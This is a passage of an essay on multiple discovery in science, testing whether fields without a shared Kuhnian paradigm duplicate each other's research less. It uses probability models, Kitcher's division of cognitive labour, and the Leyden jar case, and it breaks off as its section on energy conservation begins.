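# Do Fields Without a Shared Paradigm Produce Less Duplicated Research?

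## Multiple discovery, paradigms and the claim that connects them

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or teams independently make the same scientific discovery. Scholars have listed examples since the early nineteenth century, mostly to argue about whether science depends on gifted individuals or would reach the same results without them. Multiple discovery also bears on how researchers choose their work, because a fourth group adds little by pursuing a result that three others are about to publish.

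Duplication may be more common in some kinds of field than in others. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, argued in 1962 that young sciences go through a period when their members do not agree on problems, methods or standards of evidence. People who pursue different questions seem unlikely to find the same answers. If so, work in young sciences should be unusually hard to replace.

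### Multiples, singletons and Merton's thesis

The calculus is the most familiar example of a *multiple*, a discovery that two or more people or teams made independently, at about the same time or years apart. Isaac Newton worked it out in the mid-1660s but published almost nothing about it. Gottfried Leibniz reached it independently about ten years later and published in 1684. It is also a *rediscovery*, because Leibniz did not know that Newton already had the result. For Newton it was an *anticipation*, because somebody else published his result first (scientists now call this being scooped). If Leibniz had not worked on mathematics, the calculus might look like a *singleton*, a discovery that only one person or team ever made, as far as anyone knows.

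*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) treats simultaneous and repeated discovery as closely related, so the time between discoveries can matter less than one might expect. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence important in number theory, appeared in a posthumous work by Seki Takakazu in Japan in 1712 and in one by Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Johannes Kepler classified the semiregular tilings of the plane in 1619, and at least three later authors did it again, in 1887, 1905 and 1907. Whitty prefers to count theorems rather than whole theories, with good reason. Newton started from astronomy and Leibniz from infinitesimals, so whether they found "the same thing" depends on how loosely one describes it, and looser descriptions produce more multiples.

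The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including the apparent singletons. He held that singletons are the cases that need special explanation, whereas the common view had treated multiples as curiosities. According to the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, one of his arguments was that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton also took scientists' worry about priority as a sign that singletons are forestalled multiples, in which rivals exist but stop once somebody publishes.

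Because the thesis says only that discoveries are multiples "in principle", no list of singletons would refute it. Anyone can redescribe a singleton as a multiple that publication cut short. Two years later, Merton (1963) was more careful in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that discoveries become nearly inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators turn to the problem, and he added that these conditions were still poorly identified. Historians know who succeeded, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

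Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test the thesis on a large scale. From a database of over 40 million journal articles, they took 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an older paper (roughly, later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one). They counted papers that had displaced the same predecessor as versions of one discovery. By this measure, breakthroughs come in groups. But the measure can overcount, since two papers can displace the same predecessor by solving different problems that it left open. Li and colleagues found that a new paper and its predecessor belong to the same field 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance, but these fields are as broad as molecular biology.

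Li and colleagues' other finding, that a few discoveries have far more independent discoverers than the rest, is more useful. Merton had modelled the number of discoverers with a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when every discovery has the same expected number. Li and colleagues found a long tail instead, including in Merton's own 264 cases. Some results therefore seem much easier to duplicate than others.

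### Kuhn's paradigms

In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used *paradigm* to mean a past achievement that a scientific community accepts as the foundation for its further work, such as Newton's *Principia* or Lavoisier's *Chemistry*. Such an achievement attracts a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty to do. Kuhn compared it to a judicial decision in the common law, which later judges extend to new cases rather than merely copy. He also used the word more broadly, for everything a community shares, including its instruments and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* separates the two senses and explains that a paradigm in the narrow sense provides new puzzles, approaches to solving them, and a standard for judging the solutions.

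*Normal science* is the research a community does once it has a paradigm. Kuhn called most of it mopping up. Scientists measure the facts that are revealing under the paradigm, compare its predictions with observation, and extend the theory to cases where its meaning is still unclear. Newton's law of gravitation implied that a universal constant existed, but Newton did not need its value for the problems he worked on. Cavendish famously measured it in the 1790s, and Kuhn cites a review of some two dozen measurements between 1741 and 1901. Nobody would have had a reason to attempt these measurements without the theory. In a later chapter, *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn adds that a paradigm gives a community a criterion for choosing problems that it can assume have solutions.

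A *pre-paradigmatic* field has no paradigm that nearly all its members accept. It is divided into *schools*, each with its own beliefs about what to study and how. Kuhn's main examples are the study of light before Newton and the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century. Authors in such a field cannot take a common body of belief for granted, so they rebuild the subject from its foundations and are fairly free to choose which observations to explain. Kuhn noted that people who face the same range of phenomena at this stage do not usually examine all the same particular ones. He also conceded that fields seldom mature as suddenly as his sketch implied, so a field can lack a paradigm to varying degrees.

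Merton's conditions for a multiple include many investigators with their attention on one problem. A paradigm brings about exactly that. Hence the claim under test: **researchers who share fewer problems, methods and standards make fewer multiples, and their work is therefore less replaceable.**

Either half of the claim could be false even if the other is true. Schools of thought that do not read one another's work might duplicate it. Even where multiple discoveries are rare, showing that the work is hard to replace requires a further argument.

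### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

That further argument has to keep apart two rates and a length of time.

The *rate of simultaneous discovery* is the share of results that two or more teams reach independently before they can learn of each other's work. It is the easiest of these quantities to measure. Researchers can ask scientists whether anyone has scooped them, or look for matching entries in a database of unpublished results.

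The *rate of later rediscovery* is how often somebody finds a result again, unaware that it already exists. The economist Matt Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?* that this rate is hard to observe because the people most capable of repeating a discovery are also the most likely to hear of it, and then they work on something else. A low rate may only mean that scientists read the literature. Better evidence comes from periods when communication broke down, such as the Cold War, when American and Soviet mathematicians were partly cut off from each other. Clancy cites the case of Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had struggled with a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. This is an anecdote, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that someone else will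 soon rediscover any good result.

The *delay* is how much later the world would have had a result if its author had never done the work. Nobody can observe it directly, and it can differ between two discoverers of the same thing. Without Newton, readers would presumably still have had Leibniz's calculus in 1684. Without Leibniz they might have waited until 1704, when Newton's first full treatise on the subject reached print. (Newton might of course have published sooner, or later still, with no rival to provoke him.)

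The *duplicability* of a result is the probability that someone else would produce it within a stated time if its author did not.

### From the rate of scooping to the length of the delay

A simple formula links these quantities. Let p be the chance, in any one year, that somebody else finds the result. The chance that nobody finds it that year is 1 − p. If p stays the same and the years are independent, the chance that nobody has found it after T years is

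(1 − p)^T

and duplicability over T years is one minus that.

Clancy estimates p, the chance that somebody else publishes a result in a given year, from the rate of simultaneous discovery. Several studies of academic science suggest that a scientist has a 2 to 3% chance of losing a project to a competitor. If the project takes a year, the scientist drops it, and p stays at 2 to 3% in every year that follows, the chance that nobody has published the result after 20 years is 54 to 67%. For an important result that many people are looking for, Clancy tries a p of 10%, which lowers that chance to 12%.

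| Yearly chance p that somebody else finds the result | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Years until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 69 |
| 2% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 |

Small changes in p greatly change the wait, and p is hard to estimate. If the project takes two years instead of one, the same risk of being scooped is spread over twice the time, and Clancy's range rises from 54–67% to 74–82%.

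The assumption that p is constant is doubtful. Clancy points out that p could rise as researchers fill in the knowledge around a missing result, which may make it easier to see, or fall if the field moves on and fewer people ever look for it. The author's absence could also change p. If a well-known specialist had been keeping others away from a problem, a second discovery would become more likely once the specialist left.

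Differences between results are probably a bigger problem, and the long tail that Li and colleagues found suggests that these differences are large. Suppose that 80 of a hundred results each have a 1% chance of being found in a given year, and the other 20 have a 10% chance. The average is 2.8%, and if the formula uses that average for every result, it gives 57 still missing after 20 years. The correct number is 68, made up of about 65 of the 80 that few people were looking for and two or three of the 20 that many people were looking for. Using a field's average rate of scooping therefore underestimates how many of its results would stay missing, and it cannot identify which ones.

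### Replaceability and value

A contribution's *counterfactual impact* is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. In *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries* (2024), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that someone who wants to predict the course of science should study multiples, but someone who wants high counterfactual impact should take inspiration from singletons, the discoveries that nobody else was close to making.

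This advice is sound, but it considers only delay, and the value of the result matters too. As a rough rule, counterfactual impact is the value of having a result for a year multiplied by the number of years by which its author brought it forward. A multiple can therefore be well worth making, since a very valuable result that arrives one year early can have more impact than a minor one that would otherwise have waited a century. One reply to Wentworth goes further. It supposes that important discoveries have to come in sequence, one a year, and that each is worth a billion dollars a year. Whoever makes the next one a year early also brings forward all its successors, so the world gains a billion dollars every year for as long as the sequence lasts. Real discoveries do not follow such a regular sequence, and the gain would end at the first one that had to wait for something else.

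The opposite case, original work with little impact, is common. Another reply to Wentworth mentions John Conway's surreal numbers, a highly original piece of mathematics that led to few further discoveries. Clancy thinks that most papers and patents, if erased from history, would not be reproduced for two decades, and that most of them have little impact. A lack of demand for this work is part of why nobody else would have produced it.

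Singletons are also hard to recognise. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity are a good candidate because other scientists ignored them for decades, which shows that no one was close behind. But because they ignored his work, it changed little, and several scientists rediscovered the laws before biology adopted them. Merton took such histories as a reason not to regard duplicates as waste. A published discovery can be overlooked, and a second or third version makes it more likely that other scientists will notice it.

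In Clancy's account, the results that combine a long delay with high value are the ones that look important only in retrospect. When scientists can see in advance that a result will matter, many of them pursue it and p is high. Members of a field with a paradigm largely agree on what will matter. The lack of such agreement in a field without one is the best reason to hope that some of its neglected results are valuable. Green fluorescent protein is an example, from a mature science, of a result that looked important only in retrospect. It came out of research into how jellyfish produce light, which few scientists studied, and biologists later made it a standard tool for seeing where a protein sits in a living cell.

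## Why researchers without shared problems might duplicate each other less, or more

The claim that fields without a paradigm have fewer multiple discoveries is an inference from Kuhn's description of young sciences in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), most of which is in the second chapter. Kuhn did not state a general law about multiple discoveries. Some of his description counts against the inference, and at one point evidence for and against it appears in consecutive sentences.

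### Kuhn's argument, premise by premise

The argument begins with a field that has no standard methods or phenomena, such as early optics. Kuhn found no period between remote antiquity and the end of the seventeenth century with a single accepted view of what light is. Some writers thought it was particles that leave material bodies, some a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and some an interaction between that medium and something the eye gives off. There was no set of effects that every writer on optics felt obliged to explain.

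Writers were therefore fairly free to choose their observations, but each school favoured the effects that its own theory explained best. It accounted for the others with ad hoc additions to the theory or left them for later.

As a result, schools studied different things. In the early eighteenth century, one group of electrical experimenters regarded attraction and the generation of electricity by friction as fundamental. They treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had recently discovered, for as long as possible. Another group considered repulsion as fundamental as attraction. Others started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid. Members of the first group were unlikely to beat others to a discovery about conduction, because they hardly studied it.

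The last premise is that a paradigm directs everyone to selected problems. Benjamin Franklin's theory accounted for nearly all the known electrical effects, and Kuhn argues that it showed electricians which experiments were worth doing and which concerned effects that were secondary or too complex. For example, before Charles Coulomb found his law of electrical attraction, experimenters had measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Coulomb built special apparatus to measure the force between point charges. Electricians already accepted that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance, which gave him, and anyone else who accepted it, a reason to build such apparatus.

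Kuhn makes the point more strongly about the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. Once physicists knew that compressing a gas heats it, the theory allowed several explanations, and they did many experiments to decide between them. Kuhn suggests that they needed the theory to choose those experiments, asking of the heating effect, "how else could an experiment to elucidate it have been chosen?"

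Researchers who choose problems from the same short list will more often choose the same one, and some will get the same result. This argument is plausible, but Kuhn's qualifications weaken it. In his preface he grants that each school has something much like a paradigm of its own. He also reports that most electrical experimenters read one another's work and that their theories all drew on the same mechanical philosophy. And at least two people independently developed the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, before the field had a paradigm.

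### A simple model of crowding

The argument also leaves out how many researchers there are. Suppose that researchers pick questions at random, each question being equally likely, and let λ (lambda) be the average number of researchers per question. The number who pick any particular question then approximately follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that nobody picks it is e^(−λ), and the chance that exactly one person does is λe^(−λ). So among the questions that somebody attempts, the share that two or more people attempt is

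1 − λe^(−λ) / (1 − e^(−λ))

With 100 researchers and 400 questions, λ is 0.25 and the share is about 12%. The researchers work on about 89 of the questions, and more than one person works on 10 or 11 of those. If a paradigm leads the same 100 people to think only 50 questions are worth asking, λ rises to 2 and the share to about 69%.

| Researchers | Questions | λ | Share of attempted questions that two or more attempt |
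|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 100 | 400 | 0.25 | 12% |
| 25 | 100 | 0.25 | 12% |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 69% |
| 800 | 400 | 2 | 69% |

The risk of duplication looks higher for an individual researcher, because more people work on crowded questions. The chance that somebody else has picked the same question is 22% when λ is 0.25 and 86% when λ is 2.

The formula depends only on λ. A paradigm can raise λ by shortening the list of questions, but an influx of researchers also raises it, as the last row of the table shows. A practical need that makes one question urgent can raise it too, as Merton noted. A young field that suddenly becomes fashionable could therefore have more multiples than a small, mature one.

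Disagreement between schools reduces duplication only if it leaves fewer people working on each question, which it may not do. If a field has five schools of 20 members each, and each school recognises only ten questions, none of them shared with another school, then λ is 2 in every school. That is the same as in a united field with 100 members and 50 questions.

A paradigm can even lower λ. Kuhn held that scientists under a paradigm solve problems they could scarcely have imagined without it, and these are additional questions in the model. If Franklin's theory had closed 350 of the 400 old questions and opened 950 new ones, the 100 electricians would have been less crowded, and the share of duplicated work would have fallen to 5%. Structural biology may be a modern example. Its problems are unusually well defined, since each protein has a structure to determine, but there are very many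 proteins. Clancy reports a study in which only 2.9% of proteins involved independent discovery.

So far the model counts attempts, but attempts can fail. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, the formula still works for answered questions once λ is replaced by 0.3λ. At a λ of 2, the share of answered questions with two or more discoverers is then 27% instead of 69%. A field whose members lack good techniques could therefore have few multiples even if many of them were working on the same questions, and outsiders could mistake it for a field in which people pursued different questions.

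Others have used the same mathematics for finished discoveries. *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos?* (2011), a blog post on mathematics, treats proofs of a theorem as random arrivals from researchers who work in isolation. It measures time from when researchers first conjecture the theorem. This starting point matters for young fields, where people may not yet have thought of the question.

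In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own papers, the psychologist Simonton reports that a Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in two classic catalogues of multiples, one of them Merton's. This seems to contradict the long tail that Li and colleagues found in Merton's cases. Both may be right, since most multiples have only two or three discoverers and a few extreme cases hardly affect the overall fit. But the tail matters for the model because it suggests that researchers are not spread evenly across problems.

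### Repetition in young fields

Uneven attention is the first reason to expect more duplication in a field without a paradigm. Kuhn writes that early fact-gathering is much closer to random than later research, which fits the model above. But he adds that it is usually limited to readily available data, because nobody yet has a reason to look for anything more obscure. These data include casual observations and facts from established crafts such as medicine, calendar making and metallurgy. People with no shared theory may therefore still duplicate each other's work because they have the same materials available, such as amber, glass rods and sunlight.

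Even a modest preference for easy material increases duplication. If half of the 100 researchers in the earlier example choose among the 20 questions that are easiest to study, and the other half spread over the remaining 380, the share of attempted questions that are studied by more than one researcher rises from 12% to 26%. Most of the duplication falls on the 20 easy questions.

Kuhn gives an example in which early observers of electricity had no common paradigm but almost all left out the same detail. Chaff attracted to a rubbed glass rod will bounce off again, and few early accounts mention it. The observers seem to have thought the bounce was mechanical and therefore irrelevant, but it later turned out to be electrical repulsion.

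The habit of rebuilding a subject from its foundations could also cause repetition. If 30 authors each define the basic concepts and argue for them, some will presumably arrive at the same distinctions and elementary results. It is less clear how many of these count as multiples, because only authors who had not seen the earlier versions would be rediscovering them rather than repeating an argument. Kuhn says a paradigm ends the "constant reiteration of fundamentals", which sounds more like rival schools restating their positions than like rediscovery.

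That depends on communication, which can matter as much as crowding. If p is again the yearly chance that somebody else finds a result, and news of the first discovery takes d years to reach the people who might repeat it, the chance of a rediscovery before the news arrives is 1 − (1 − p)^d. In a crowded field with a p of 10% and news that takes a year, it is 10%. In a sparse field with a p of 1% and news that takes 20 years, it is 18%. (The economist Jürg Niehans also put communication at the centre of a model of multiple discovery.)

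Results may well spread slowly in young fields. According to Kuhn, specialist journals and societies have usually appeared when a group first accepted a paradigm, and before then researchers tended to publish in books for anyone interested in the subject. A new result might therefore appear in one chapter of a long book that also rebuilt the whole field. On the other hand, outsiders could understand such books, and early researchers on electricity did read each other's work. Communication is often poor in fields without a paradigm, but it doesn't have to be.

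### Dividing up a shared agenda

Agreement on problems could also reduce duplication, because people who know which questions are open, and who is working on them, can choose something else. Philosophers have studied a version of this idea for several decades. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists who all want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so every chemist uses it, and they all fail because only model-building would have worked.

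To find a better arrangement, Kitcher supposes that n workers give a method a chance of success of

p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the highest chance of success that a method can reach with any number of workers, rather than a yearly chance, and k describes how quickly extra workers bring the method closer to that limit. Suppose there are 100 chemists, the limits are 50% for crystallography and 30% for model-building, and k is 0.1. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances add up. If everyone uses crystallography, the chance of finding the structure is 50%. With the best split, 53 chemists on crystallography and 47 on model-building, it is 79%.

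Kitcher then replaces these truth-seekers with chemists who want a prize. If a method works, everyone who used it has an equal chance of winning. A chemist using a crowded method will switch if the other offers a better chance of winning. With the same numbers as before, the switching stops at a split of 63 to 37, and the chance of success is again 79%, nearly as good as a planner would achieve.

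This can fail when a method needs a critical mass of workers before it yields anything. Nobody wants to be the first to switch to it, so a large community can remain stuck on another method. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can move a whole group at once.

The philosopher Michael Strevens applied similar reasoning to the *priority rule*, by which the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and those close behind get little or none. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) presents the rule as a way of allocating effort among research programmes for the benefit of society. The rule bears on multiples because, if second place is worth nothing, scientists have a reason to avoid programmes with many strong competitors.

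These theories support a weaker conclusion about multiples than one might expect. Kitcher's chemists all work on the same question, and even after the prize spreads them over two methods, 63 of them still race each other using the same one. The model also requires three things that are in short supply in a field without a paradigm: a known set of rival methods, an answer that everyone can recognise as right or wrong, and agreement on how promising each method is. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2020) describe the standard account of the priority rule as one about "pre-existing research programs". They doubt that the rule works as that account claims, because of how news of discoveries spreads through a community.

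Disagreement, like the prize, can lead scientists to pursue different options. In his general statement of the problem, Kitcher allows scientists to evaluate the options differently, in which case each can choose what looks best and the group will still spread out. A young field may already have this diversity, whereas a field with shared standards has to create it through rewards or planning.

Whether a shared agenda lowers duplication depends heavily on what researchers know about each other's plans. In *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, the investor Nakajima (2026) gave an example with sixteen boxes, one of which contains a prize. Eight searchers each receive a clue that points to the right box 20% of the time, and each can open one box.

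| How the searchers choose | Average number of different boxes opened | Chance that somebody finds the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows a private clue | 6.2 | 83% |
| They pool their clues and all open the likeliest box | 1 | 38% |
| They pool their clues, choose separately and split the prize if several find it | 2.7 | 60% |
| A coordinator pools the clues and assigns the eight likeliest boxes | 8 | 86% |

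Pooling the clues gives everyone better information but greatly increases duplication unless somebody assigns the boxes. The third row has much the same reward as Kitcher's model but a worse outcome. Kitcher's chemists can see how many people use each method and adjust one at a time, while Nakajima's searchers choose without seeing where the others are going. In a real field, a published list of important open problems would resemble the third row, and a list that also named the people working on each problem would be closer to the fourth.

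Following private clues spreads Nakajima's searchers out less when they sometimes copy a common source, and once the chance of copying passes about 79%, the prize-splitters do better. Researchers who share no paradigm may still have had the same teacher or read the same popular book.

Rewards for priority can also make it harder to see what others are doing. Merton quotes followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon, who complained in the late 1820s that men of science risked repeating experiments because no official inventory of discoveries existed, and that fear of a competitor drove them to work in haste and isolation. *MACC* (2026), a paper on how to organise scientific exploration, similarly argues that rewards for priority and novelty now lead researchers to withhold results, so different groups repeat tests of the same hypotheses. The priority rule thus gives scientists a reason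 to avoid crowded problems, but also a reason to hide work that would show others which problems are crowded. Neither the philosophers' models nor these complaints establish which effect is larger.

Duplication can also be useful. Merton warned that a funder who allows only one grant per problem may prevent the problem from being solved. If each attempt at a hard problem has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 94%. He also noted that independent discoveries of the same thing help to confirm it, although scientists have sometimes arrived independently at the same error. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that Kitcher and Strevens's defence of the priority rule assumes that first results are reliable, while the rule discourages researchers from checking them.

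### Duplicates that nobody recognises

A count of multiples includes only those that somebody has noticed. To notice one, a person has to judge that two results are the same, which is hardest where people lack common terms and standards. Gross argues in *Do disputes over priority tell us anything about science?* that discovery is a social judgment made in retrospect, with no objective moment, and uses the dispute between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally over the brain hormone TRF as his example. Kuhn suspected that "When was oxygen discovered?" is the wrong sort of question. Even if both views are wrong, judging that two results are the same still requires a standard of comparison.

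Such a standard helped eighteenth-century electricians recognize that two different theories were equivalent. In 1759, after Franklin's theory had gained acceptance, Robert Symmer proposed a version with two electrical fluids instead of one. Electricians stayed divided over it for many years but, as Kuhn explains, they quickly concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, which were therefore equivalent. They could reach this conclusion because they agreed on what counted as a test. Rival schools of optics before Newton would have found it much harder to recognize such an equivalence.

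Unrecognised overlap can make two very different fields look identical in the historical record. Suppose that 30% of the results in a young field overlap with somebody else's, but people recognise only 30% of those overlaps. The record will show duplication for 9% of results. It will also show 9% for a mature field where 12% of results overlap and people recognise 75% of the cases. In the crowding model, a true rate of 30% corresponds to 100 researchers working on about 150 questions, and a rate of 12% to 100 researchers working on 400.

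Methods that rely on citations are especially likely to miss duplicates. Clancy describes Michaël Bikard's technique, which identifies twin discoveries by looking for papers that later authors cite together. If each school cites only its own version of a result, the technique will miss the pair. Simonton concluded that even the classic catalogues may greatly undercount multiples, particularly those with few discoverers.

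Later readers can also overcount duplication, because vague ideas make it easy to find the same one in two authors who meant different things. The recorded rate of duplication in a young field is therefore weak evidence of the true rate until somebody has compared the results in detail.

Researchers may also repeat work because they read a rival school's paper without realising that it contains the answer they are looking for. Poor recognition would then raise the true rate of duplication while lowering the recorded rate. It also makes it harder to judge whether a discoverer was replaceable. If two schools each have a result and neither understands the other's version, the result would still exist without one of its discoverers, but that discoverer's own school might lack it for years.

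### Telling the mechanisms apart

Counting multiples before and after a field acquires a paradigm would not isolate the paradigm's effect, because specialist journals and a common vocabulary tend to arrive with it. The paradigm may concentrate attention, but the journals should reduce rediscovery, and the common vocabulary should make the remaining duplicates easier to see. A better test would be to examine where the multiples occur and who makes them.

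If Kuhn's description of schools explains the pattern, multiples in a young field should occur mostly between members of the same school. They should also become more common when a paradigm arrives, even if the number of researchers stays the same. If crowding explains the pattern, a paradigm should make no difference when the number of researchers per question stays the same. Mature fields with more puzzles than researchers should then have few multiples, and fashionable questions in immature fields should have many.

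When researchers rely on easily available material, they should often duplicate each other's elementary results, even across different schools, while most of the advanced results in the same field are found only once. An average duplication rate for the whole field would hide this difference, which matters a great deal to a researcher deciding what to work on.

Slow communication produces duplicate discoveries that are years apart, made by people separated by language, politics or specialism. These should become rarer when a good journal or index appears. Crowding produces duplicates that are close together in time, often made by people who read the same journals.

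If researchers successfully divide the work, multiples should be rarer than the random model predicts for the same degree of crowding. The difference should grow when researchers can see what others are doing and shrink when they keep their projects secret. Merton mentions an institution that would have allowed a test of this, the Bio-Sciences Information Exchange in the United States. It aimed to spare scientists the distress of having a manuscript ready to send and then finding that someone else had already done the work.

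If contemporaries often fail to recognize duplicates, historians should find overlooked ones in old fields once a later theory supplies a common vocabulary. One could also measure recognition directly by giving specialists pairs of results that are known to be equivalent but come from different schools, and counting how many pairs they match. If they matched 30% in a young field and 75% in a mature one, and the two fields had equal recorded rates of duplication, the true rate would be two and a half times as high in the young field.

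## Two cases from physics: the Leyden jar and the conservation of energy

Physicists made at least two famous multiple discoveries before they had an agreed theory of the subject. Experimenters in Pomerania and Holland built the Leyden jar, the first device for storing electric charge, about three months apart in 1745–46. Kuhn traced the conservation of energy to twelve people working between about 1830 and 1850. Historians dispute both cases, which seem to count against the claim that researchers without a paradigm seldom duplicate each other. In the second case, they dispute whether the twelve discovered the same thing.

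### The Leyden jar

The earliest Leyden jar was a glass bottle of liquid with a nail or metal rod reaching into it. An experimenter held the bottle in one hand and touched the nail to an electrical machine that generated charge by friction. The University of Flensburg's *Leyden Jars* explains in modern terms that the liquid and the hand are conductors and the glass insulates them from each other. Charge inside the bottle attracts opposite charge to the hand, which lets the bottle hold far more charge than the nail could alone. When the experimenter touched the nail with the other hand, the charge flowed through the body and gave a severe shock.

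Normally somebody has to hold a Leyden jar, or otherwise connect its outside to the ground, while it charges. Electricians of the time had learned instead to insulate the object they were charging. In the 1730s the French chemist Charles Dufay had concluded that an object would take a charge only if it stood on a thick insulating support. Jardim and Guerra (2017), in *República das Letras, Academias e Sociedades Científicas no século XVIII*, describe how his position in the Paris Academy of Sciences helped make this a rule that guided later research.

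Ewald Georg von Kleist was dean of the cathedral chapter at Cammin, in Pomerania. Sawicki (2018), in *Kleist vs. Musschenbroek*, dates his experiment to 11 October 1745. Setting fire to alcohol with a spark was a popular trick at the electrical shows then in fashion, and the historian John Heilbron, in *Kleist, Ewald Georg von*, thinks that Kleist was trying to build a portable version. He put a nail into a narrow-necked medicine glass that held alcohol as fuel, and touched the nail to his electrical machine. When he then took hold of the nail, the shock astonished him. He wrote to a professor at Halle that the effect was powerful only when he held the bottle in his hand. If he set it on a table and brought a finger near, he got no spark, "only a fiery hissing".

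Kleist reported this to several German scholars but did not make clear that somebody had to hold the bottle during charging, and Heilbron writes that none of them could repeat it. Early in 1746 Andreas Cunaeus, a lawyer who experimented for pleasure, received the same kind of shock in the laboratory of Pieter van Musschenbroek, a professor at Leiden. Musschenbroek's description was more exact, and other experimenters could follow it.

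### Did belief in an electrical fluid lead to the jar?

Kuhn told the story as an example of what a school can achieve. He wrote that several members of the school that thought of electricity as a fluid had the idea of bottling it, and that the jar was the immediate result. He added that someone exploring nature casually or at random might never have found it, but that at least two people did. On this reading, a school can produce a multiple without a paradigm that the whole field accepts, if the school's beliefs direct several members to the same experiment.

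Heilbron's account of Kleist does not fit this well. (Heilbron had been Kuhn's student, and Kuhn based part of his description of the electrical schools on Heilbron's unpublished work.) Kleist seems to have wanted a better lighter, and a container for electrical fluid was an accidental by-product. According to accepted theory, his arrangement should not even have worked, because electrical matter could pass through glass as thick as the bottom of a bottle and should have escaped through a hand underneath. Heilbron calls the Leiden experiment a "similar chance experiment".

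There is some evidence for Kuhn's version at Leiden. A text of 1917, which the University of South Florida's *Leyden Jar* reproduces, attributes the discovery to an attempt by Musschenbroek and Cunaeus to collect the supposed fluid in a bottle half full of water. If so, Kuhn was right about one of the two inventions. But a text written some 170 years later is poor evidence of what anyone intended, and books on this subject are unusually unreliable. Sawicki checked 117 of them and found 254 errors, many of which had passed from one book to the next. Only six books had none. (He has also written a biography of Kleist as a great discoverer, and he may be a strict marker.)

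Even the nature of the accident is in doubt. In the usual story, Kleist broke Dufay's rule without realising it by holding the bottle while standing on the ground. *Closing the Loop* (2022), a paper on his letters and apparatus, argues instead that Kleist was insulated from the ground, and that the way he operated his generator completed a circuit that charged the bottle strongly. If this is right, Kleist made no mistake, but the shock would still have been a surprise.

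Kuhn's contrast between a believer in the fluid and a casual explorer leaves out people like Kleist, who had a practical aim and worked towards it with common equipment. Anybody who followed the electrical shows could get a machine, a nail and a bottle. Whitty suggests that in mathematics a new and fast-growing area attracts many clever people, who independently uncover some of its basic truths. Whitty also suggests that mathematical results which need "big machinery" are less likely to have two discoverers, because few people can use it. Electricity in 1745 was new and popular, and the jar needed almost no machinery. Easy access to equipment and the large number of experimenters could explain why the jar was discovered more than once, without any shared belief about fluids.

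Dufay's rule may also have made experts less likely to make the discovery. Kleist and Cunaeus had both studied law, and an amateur might have been quicker than a professor to pick up a bottle that, under the rule, belonged on an insulating stand. This is conjecture, but if it is right, looser standards helped produce the duplication.

The two inventions may also not have been independent. Kleist had been a student at Leiden, and Chemistry World's *The shocking start to the electrical age* raises the possibility that he wrote to friends there. Sawicki dates Kleist's first known letter about his experiment, sent to Berlin, to 4 November 1745, which left about two months for the news to travel before the Leiden experiment. Jardim and Guerra explain that scholars of the time reported results mainly by letter. Sawicki nevertheless treats the Leiden experiment as independent, and nobody seems to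 have found a letter that settles the matter. If one did reach Musschenbroek's laboratory, Cunaeus was repeating Kleist's experiment, and the jar is a singleton.

The electricians of 1745 may also have had more in common than Kuhn's description implies, which makes the jar a less clear case of duplication in a field without a paradigm. Kuhn counted almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters, whereas Heilbron refers to a general theory that electricians accepted. *Sparks and Lightning* similarly credits the French physicist Jean-Antoine Nollet with a system that, until 1752, had wider support than any earlier electrical theory. The jar helped to destroy this consensus. On the old theory, thinner glass should have leaked more, but experimenters found that it gave a stronger shock.

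Contemporaries could easily tell that the two devices were the same. Daniel Gralath, an experimenter in Danzig who confirmed Kleist's result, told Nollet that Kleist had been first, but Nollet continued to credit only Musschenbroek. Joseph Priestley's history of electricity did not mention Kleist in its first edition (1767) but gave him priority in its second (1769). Anyone who compiled a list of multiple discoveries from the first edition would have missed this one.

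### Kuhn's twelve pioneers of energy conservation

The principle of energy conservation is that energy can change form, for instance from motion to heat, but the total in an isolated system stays the same. At the start of the nineteenth century, physicists accepted a similar law only for mechanical systems without friction, where they held that *living force*, each body's mass multiplied by the square of its velocity, was conserved in total. They did not agree about heat. The French engineer Sadi Carnot, who founded the theory of heat engines in 1824, assumed at first that heat was a fluid that did work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, as water does in turning a mill, and that none of it was used up.

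Kuhn's *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959) is the starting point for most later histories of the subject. *Thermodynamics and Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (Kipnis, 2014) quotes the passage in which Kuhn divided his twelve people into three groups.

| What they put forward | Who and when |
|---|---|
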